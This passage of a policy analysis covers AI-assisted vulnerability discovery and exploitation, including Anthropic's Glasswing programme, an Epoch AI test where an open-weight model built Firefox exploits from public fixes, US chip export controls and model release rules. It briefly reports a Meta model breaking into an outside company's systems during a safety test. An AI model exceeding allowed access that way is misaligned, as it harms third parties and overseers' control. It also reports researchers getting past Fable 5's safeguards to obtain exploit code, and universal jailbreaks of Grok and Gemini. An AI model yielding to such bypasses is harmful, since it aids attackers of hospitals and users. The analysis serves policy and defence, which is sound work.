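VulnCheck, a security company, calls the results underwhelming. It counts only 217 fixes, because it uses Anthropic's public list of individual findings instead of the dashboard. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) had noticed a similar mismatch in September. He also found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

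In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, since attackers could use them. For each finding in its list, it publishes a coded fingerprint that outsiders can later check the details against. But Anthropic's two counts of fixes disagree, and the need for secrecy does not explain why.

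KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sides' figures, accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but points out that the public counts leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Those products may matter more than most of the open-source projects.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This could mean either that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers or that defenders fixed the useful ones in time. The figure covers only attacks that somebody noticed.

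I think Glasswing helped large companies that repair and update their own software, but helped volunteers much less. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic accepted that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived" in attackers' hands.

### A fix can start the clock

Attackers can learn where a flaw is from a published fix. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a security fix before Mozilla has delivered it to users. The time between publication and delivery is called the "patch gap". Attacking users during this gap once took considerable skill and time.

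In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could build attacks from published security fixes. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours per attempt. The model built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and each cost about $1,000 in compute. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacks let an attacker read a file on a user's computer once the user opened the attacker's web page.

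The $1,000 excludes the cost of preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including a realistic test environment, so a beginner starting from scratch could not have repeated it for $1,000. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same total spending, though they might succeed with a better model or better instructions. Epoch AI also reported a separate flaw that the recent attacks had relied on. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

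The result still means that releasing a fix can help attackers, who can start from the repair instead of having to find the flaw themselves. Every user who has not received the fix remains exposed. Keeping source code secret helps only partly, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work from the finished program, as it did with Windows.

Leaving flaws alone would be worse, since attackers can look for them too. But defenders can shorten the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them quickly. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*), and both Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. But the six versions that GLM-5.3 broke into came out within six weeks. If a developer publishes a fix seven days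 before shipping it and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for five days even if they all update immediately.

The same problem affects the timetable for disclosing flaws. The custom is for finders to wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that this custom wrongly assumes the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline presses slow suppliers to fix flaws faster, but it could also expose their customers if they miss it.

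### Browsers, hospitals and factories

Whether a lead of four to seven months is long enough depends on how long the whole repair process takes. The table counts days from when a closed model gains a hacking ability, with each month counted as 30 days. The 56 days are the time between Glasswing's launch and its expansion to more healthcare, power and water organisations. The 14 days for writing a browser fix match Anthropic's average for serious flaws. All other durations are illustrative assumptions.

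| Step | Browser | Hospital network | Industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software supplier gets access | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| Supplier finds and confirms the flaw | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| Supplier writes and tests the fix | 14 | 30 | 90 |
| Most users install it | 14 | 90 | 365 |
| **Total** | **42** | **206** | **541** |
| If the lead is four months (120 days) | 78 days to spare | 86 days late | 421 days late |
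| If the lead is seven months (210 days) | 168 days to spare | 4 days to spare | 331 days late |

The browser is safe from this flaw well before open-weight models catch up. The hospital is protected just in time if the lead is seven months, but too late if it is four. It would gain most from faster installation or earlier access. If its suppliers had received the model on the first day, the total would fall to 150 days, which is 60 days early with the longer lead but still 30 days late with the shorter one.

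Once attackers have a capable open-weight model, defenders have much less time to install each new fix before someone exploits the flaw. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would have 12 days to use it against the slower browser users in this example, 88 against the hospital and 363 against the factory. Some attackers may need less than two days. A researcher at the security firm Dream saw an attacker produce a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). He said most organisations take longer than that just to convene an approval meeting.

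No plausible improvement in patching would get all industrial equipment fixed within the lead time. Operators often can't stop a plant to update a controller, and some old devices have nobody to write a fix or no way to install one, as Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. Owners of this equipment need protections that don't depend on a fix, such as disconnecting it from the internet, monitoring any connections that remain, and keeping a way to run the plant by hand. Many of these protections take weeks rather than years, so a factory can put them in place during the lead time.

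### Signs of wasted time, and who is left out

To judge whether the lead time is helping, officials should first check whether fixes are being installed. Anthropic warns that a fix in its count may not be widely installed, and a hospital that still runs the old version remains vulnerable no matter how many fixes are released. A useful programme would measure the share of exposed machines running the repaired software and how many days it took to reach that share.

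Findings also wait in queues before that point. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings in open-source software as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the findings that went through this review. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report others. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck takes this rise as a sign that other people find the same flaws while reports wait, and some of those people could be attackers.

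Another bad sign is that defenders get access later than attackers do. Glasswing's first group included few organisations from power, water or healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in those industries. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The first 200 or so partners were at most 0.2% of that number.

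Wider access came in October, about two months after GLM-5.3 was released. Anthropic now offers vetted security teams three levels of access with progressively fewer safeguards. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked 46 at the most restricted level and none at the next, where it completed 34. Anthropic also started a programme in October for defenders of industrial systems.

Anthropic started with a small group to limit the risk of leaks, and chose partners whose software many others depend on. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, it protects millions of customers who never use the model. But this approach leaves out volunteer maintainers without time to handle reports of flaws, suppliers in countries the programme has not reached, and small organisations that run old or custom-built software.

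Some of these defenders can use open-weight models without anyone's permission, though attackers get the same models on the same day. A small hospital with no security staff mainly needs suppliers that deliver fixes automatically, and someone to install the rest.

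## Restricting access to chips and computing power

Governments can try to give defenders more time by slowing down rival developers, and AI chips are the easiest thing to keep from those rivals. People can take research ideas with them when they leave a company, and thieves can copy a model's weights, but nobody can copy a chip. Developers also need chips in large numbers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites estimates that the number could rise to millions by 2030. Very few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used with them. A government can control most of the world's supply by regulating those few companies.

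### What chip controls can and cannot slow

Chip controls can slow the training of frontier models and the running of models at scale. A country short of chips may still train one excellent model, but it can run fewer copies for its businesses, researchers and hackers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year even though the United States had far more compute in total. Chinese models have instead trailed by about seven months, which shows that a country with far fewer chips can still train models that are only slightly behind.

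The controls do almost nothing to limit the use of a finished open-weight model, because running one copy takes only a few chips. Data centres full of American chips already run Chinese models for customers (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). A hacker who wants to use GLM-5.3 can download it and rent a server like anyone else.

Restricting access to chips can indirectly affect hackers who use open-weight models. The strongest of these models come from Chinese companies, so anything that delays those companies also delays the models that hackers everywhere download.

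### The American rules since 2022

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, began requiring a licence for chips above certain speeds. Nvidia responded with versions that computed almost as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them under the limits.

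BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 to catch those versions. It also began requiring licences for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was located. Nvidia then designed the H20, a slower chip that still ran trained models well. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours stricter controls, counted orders from three Chinese companies for more than 1.3 million H20 chips, worth over $16 billion. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, according to CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*.

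Chips also reached China through other countries. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to close that route with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that depended on the buyer's country. Industry and American allies protested. On 13 May, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS said it would not be enforced (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

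BIS promised a replacement but did not issue one for 18 months. In the meantime, it was unclear whether Chinese companies' branches in places like Malaysia could buy chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in guidance that they could not, and that the 2023 requirement had applied all along (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). Nobody knows how many chips such branches bought in that year, and the guidance did not make data centres stop using them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

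The United States has also loosened some controls. In January 2026, BIS began to consider applications for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Sales to China may not exceed half the number sold in the United States, and an outside laboratory has to check every shipment, according to the Federal Register (2026). The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

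Under these rules, a Chinese company could still rent chips in an Nvidia data centre in another country and use them over the internet without importing them. BIS (2026) describes its latest rule, in force since 19 November, as a way to stop remote access from undermining the limits on physical shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out what changed:

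- Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, unless the buyer is American-owned.
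- BIS formally repealed most of the 2025 diffusion rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

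Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, so a limit of 750 chips is sensible for preventing it. But that limit is much too high to prevent misuse of a model that has already been trained. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, 750 chips can run 93 copies, and eight agents were enough for the July attack on Taiwan's government.

There are also ways round the rule. A supplier has to know who its customers are, but customers can hide behind shell companies. Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

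### The chips China has anyway

Chinese developers can use chips made in China, smuggled in or rented abroad. The first group is the easiest to estimate. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how much power the buildings at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia could handle, based on the number and size of the cooling units in satellite pictures. It then uses Huawei's estimated sales to judge which chips were inside.

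Cottier and Bye estimated that the Horinger site in China had computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 36,000 and 141,000. That was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the Tennessee site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%. Horinger is one of the largest sites in China, though Cottier and Bye think two others may match or slightly exceed it.

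Comparing single sites reveals little about whole countries. Export controls are one reason for the difference, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* cites a shortage of capital as another. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in one. DeepSeek's chief executive, however, says his own company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips" and never money.

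Huawei cannot make up the shortfall soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the American controls also cover. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as China will make that year, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

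Chinese-made chips nevertheless already run some popular models, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Using them this way could free Nvidia chips for training. Training on Chinese chips is harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. But the food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

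Smuggling may bring in more computing power than a site like Horinger provides. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, over five times the power capacity of Horinger's AI buildings. Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. When a server made in Taiwan travels through Malaysia to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import from Taiwan. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China.

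Some mismatch is normal, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate the 2026 trade at about $11 billion or more using public statistics alone, though licensed H200s could account for part of that. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also relies on private data that outsiders can't check.

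Rented compute is the least certain of the three. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says researchers know roughly how much physical compute China makes and acquires, but not how much it rents. Cloud companies don't publish the figure and apparently don't give it to the American government either. Requiring American cloud companies to report it would be an inexpensive way to find out how much the November rule matters.

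### Finding chips that have moved

Inspectors cannot visit every data centre. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* notes that documented smuggling profits far exceed the budget of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces chip export controls. It recommends that the law require chips to have a way to verify their location.

One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. The test would therefore detect a chip that had been moved from Malaysia to China, but not a Chinese company using a chip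 in Malaysia over the internet.

Congress is considering several bills on smuggling and remote access, including the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. On 23 November, the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian entities. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

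In response to the new pressure, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for related projects. A rule can therefore cut supply well beyond what it forbids, at least at first.

### Turning lost compute into months

A developer that loses half its compute can wait until more chips and better methods together double what the remaining half can do. If both improve at steady rates, the delay in months is:

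12 × ln(1/f) / ln(g × e)

Here f is the fraction of its compute the developer keeps, g is the factor by which its compute grows each year, and e is the factor by which the compute needed for the same result falls each year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that worldwide capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. Using that figure for g and Ho's best guess of 10 for e, losing half its compute sets the developer back by 12 × ln 2 / ln 33, or about 2.4 months.

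| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lose half | Lose three-quarters | Lose 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 months | 13.9 months | 23.1 months |
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 4.4 months | 8.8 months | 14.6 months |
| 3× (older standard estimate) | 3.6 months | 7.3 months | 12.1 months |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2.4 months | 4.8 months | 7.9 months |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 1.6 months | 3.3 months | 5.4 months |

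Stricter American controls could realistically halve Chinese companies' compute relative to that of the United States. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a comparison of American policy options by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that the United States will have six times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027. It would have 12 times as much if it strictly enforced its limits on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the licences to sell H200 chips to China.

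In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang says the United States has roughly seven times China's compute and a lead of six to nine months. For a sevenfold difference in compute, the formula gives a lead of 6.7 months with the tenfold gain and just over ten months with the threefold gain. The first result fits Wang's estimate well, but this could be luck, because a country's total compute is not the same as what its best developer uses for training, and Chinese developers also save compute through distillation.

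Moonshot expects a much bigger effect. It usually puts out a major release every six months, but people familiar with the company told The Business Times that the gap between releases could grow to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas compute. The News International reports that Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

Moonshot's figure makes sense if each release needs a fixed amount of computing and the company loses about half its supply, which then stops growing. The first release would come six months late and the second a year late. The formula instead assumes that the remaining supply keeps growing as fast as the world's, which is optimistic for a company that expanded its supply by renting abroad. But if each release still came as close to the frontier as before, releasing every 12 months instead of every six would add only three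 months to the average lag, because the average age of the company's latest model would rise from three months to six.

Together, these estimates suggest that halving Chinese compute would delay Chinese models by roughly two to six months. I have little confidence in either end of that range. Moonshot's forecast comes from anonymous sources and describes a complete loss of overseas access, which smuggling and shell companies will probably prevent. Developers could also keep more compute for training by serving fewer customers, and a particular hacking skill may be delayed by more or less than the average.

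A few months could still matter to defenders. The hospital in the earlier example needed 206 days to install a fix, 86 more than a four-month lead would give it. Extending the lead by 2.4 months would leave the hospital two weeks short, and extending it by three months would give it just enough time. But the delay helps only if no American, European or other developer releases a comparable open-weight model first.

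### The case against the controls

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls push China to make its own chips, and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American ones. One way to test this is with Rhodium Group's projections for 2030, which compare strict enforcement with a more permissive policy that channels Chinese demand through American cloud companies.

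| American compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive policy | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 17× | 5× |

Strict enforcement leaves a larger gap whether Chinese production grows quickly or slowly. Huang's argument depends on the policy changing how fast production grows. Even if strict enforcement caused Chinese production to grow quickly when it would otherwise have grown slowly, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold with or without strict enforcement, and strict enforcement would have made it wider in the years before. But by then China would depend much less on American chips, so the United States would have less influence afterwards.

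Some evidence supports Huang's view. Hugging Face reports that Chinese chips have begun to power training runs as well as finished models. It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, since the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry anyway.

Much of the burden of chip restrictions falls on people they don't target. Data centre operators in Southeast Asia that signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and legitimate buyers in Malaysia or Brazil now need a licence because of what others might do with the hardware. China can also retaliate. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. China then announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronics need, and in November both governments suspended their measures for a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs'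 *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Officials who count on a chip rule for extra lead time should allow for the chance that a government will give it up in negotiations.

The controls also target a country rather than the people most likely to misuse a model. In China, they slow careful and careless developers alike, and hospitals as much as intelligence agencies. A ransomware gang in a country without restrictions can buy the same chips as before.

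Hackers aside, supporters of the controls expect AI to take over more and more of AI research, which could let the side with more chips turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. Some of them, including Anthropic, also want frontier development to slow down, and argue that the United States can safely do so only if China slows down too. Huang sees AI-driven research as another step in ordinary progress. If he is right, the controls gain a few months but have considerable drawbacks, and their value depends on what defenders do with the time.

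## Restricting the release of models

Chip controls slow the training of new models. Governments also have several ways to try to control a finished model before it reaches the public.

| Choice | What it reaches | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Only harm that leads to a lawsuit or prosecution afterwards | Every release |
| Voluntary testing | Developers that agree to take part | Developers that decline, and dangers the tests miss |
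| Mandatory review before release | Every developer the government can punish for skipping it | Foreign developers, and domestic ones that release despite bad results |
| Licensing | The same developers, which now need permission | Foreign developers, and models below the licensing threshold |
| Limits on who may use a closed model | Customers whose identity the developer can check | False identities, stolen accounts, and similar models from other companies |
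| Limits on publishing weights | Domestic developers, download sites and cloud companies | Foreign publishers, and copies that people already have |

None of these choices covers a model that its developer uses only internally, unless the rule also applies to training or internal use. All except the first depend on a test for whether a model is dangerous enough for the rule to apply.

### The American experience in 2026

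The United States tried several of these options within a month. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

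Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that both models were under export controls, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access without a licence, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

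The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but if it is right, foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could get the same help from other models.

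Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day absence.

Also on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It gave the government the partners' names. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making this process the norm because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as ordinary users. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

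### Why critics call this licensing

A developer under a licensing system needs the government's permission to release a model. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, treats the request to OpenAI as the sign that Anthropic was not a special case.

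Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would block any attempt. The Commerce Department avoided this problem by using existing export controls.

A formal licensing system would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal. The White House finished its framework in August but has kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. The non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

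Secrecy makes it easier to abuse the power to restrict models. The administration had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who suspects that the shutdown was part of that dispute. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could approve a favoured company's model and hold back a competitor's. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the shutdown, also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases. The disagreement is therefore more about who decides to stop a release, and by what rules, than about whether the government should ever do so.

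### What the American measures achieved

The clearest results are the new filter and Anthropic's promise to give the government earlier access to its most capable models. The delays probably did little to help defenders. Holding back a model helps them only if they can use it in the meantime. OpenAI's partners could use its model, but Anthropic's Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else for at least two weeks.

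The framework also reportedly leaves out the models that are hardest to control. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report that it does not apply to open-weight models, citing three people familiar with it. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), it covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though the government might review an exempt model later if its abilities increased sharply. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in the same month the White House finished the framework.

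Suppose an open-weight model will match a new closed model 150 days after the closed one is ready. With a 30-day review, only selected defenders can use the closed model for the first 30 days. For the next 120 days, criminals can use it too, but only with its safeguards on. After that, they can use the open-weight model without safeguards. The review delays criminals' access to the closed model by 30 days, which has some value because criminals do misuse guarded models. It doesn't delay their access to the open-weight model, unless it also slows a rival that was distilling the closed model.

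Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a safety test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor. Under the exemption, the successor would avoid the testing that Muse Spark 1.1 would need. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, sees no reason for this difference. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies against proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models. He agrees with them that a general ban on open-weight models would be a terrible idea.

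### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model, including an open-weight one, poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Any company that offers such a model in the EU, whether American or Chinese, must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the law's paperwork, but not from these duties.

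European developers do not need permission to release a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer after a release, or order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall works for a closed model but does not retrieve weights that people have downloaded. Before it had these powers, the Commission had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos. It confirmed an agreement on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

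Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public on the mainland. The rules apply to services, so a company that only publishes weights for people abroad to download does not need to register. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. A model could therefore satisfy the Chinese authorities and still help someone in another country hack into a hospital's computers.

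### Why open weights are the hard case

AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban accounts, improve filters or withdraw the model. The main remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which users can often remove.

Attackers may not even need to remove a model's refusals. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits without a stated malicious purpose. CAISI ran these tests with the model's refusals intact, so the results show only the minimum help that a determined attacker could get.

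MacCarthy replies that people can get round the safeguards on closed models too. The Next Web gives some support for this, reporting that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can patch their models once they learn of a jailbreak, whereas nobody can patch every copy of GLM-5.2.

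A review has no real force unless the models that fail it can be banned. The usual objection is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that all of these companies are subject to American law. A ban would make a dangerous model harder to find and use, which would probably deter amateurs and most businesses. It would do little against a state or a skilled gang, which needs only one copy and a few chips.

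Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks export controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints. The US government has so far avoided export controls on published weights. The Biden administration's 2025 diffusion rule restricted exports of some closed models' weights but exempted published weights (*The Open Weight Paradox*).

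American law is another obstacle. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech. If they do, a rule against publishing them would be censorship of a kind the First Amendment rarely allows. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for that question to be settled.

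By mid-October, the United States had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor blacklisted their developers for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that found these models in wide use across the American economy, often untracked. The report's first recommendation was to build an American alternative.

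### The unilateralist's curse

A single developer can make a dangerous capability public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes why this is a problem even when everyone means well. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each will take it if they believe it would do more good than harm. Whether the action is taken then depends on the most optimistic person. If it is in fact harmful, that person has overestimated its value the most.

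Suppose five developers have similar models, and publishing the weights of any of them would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe, independently of the others. As in the earlier calculation for disasters, the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

With ten developers it would be 65%, although every one of them is right nine times out of ten.

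One remedy is for the developers to decide as a group. The table also shows what happens to a harmless release if each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a harmless release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can publish | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

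Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic developer then blocks many useful releases. Requiring a majority limits both problems. Bostrom and his co-authors also suggest less formal approaches, in which people in this position talk to one another first or hold back when they suspect that most of the others would disagree.

Pooling judgements helps only to the extent that the developers' mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they are all wrong 10% of the time, and voting does not reduce the risk. Real developers share some tests and methods, so the true chance of a harmful release is probably between 10% and 41%. The calculation also leaves out developers' commercial reasons to publish, which voting would not remove.

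Using the same numbers, suppose a national rule requires a good review, which cuts a developer's chance of a mistaken release from 10% to 2%. If the rule covers four of the five developers, the chance of at least one mistaken release falls from 41% to about 17%, so a rule can be well worth having even if it misses one developer. If it covers only one of the five, the chance is still 36%. An American rule is currently closer to the second case, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

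### The case for openness

The June shutdown is an argument for open weights. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it in one evening because of a letter they had no part in. Someone with their own copy of a model can keep using it whatever its developer or a government decides.

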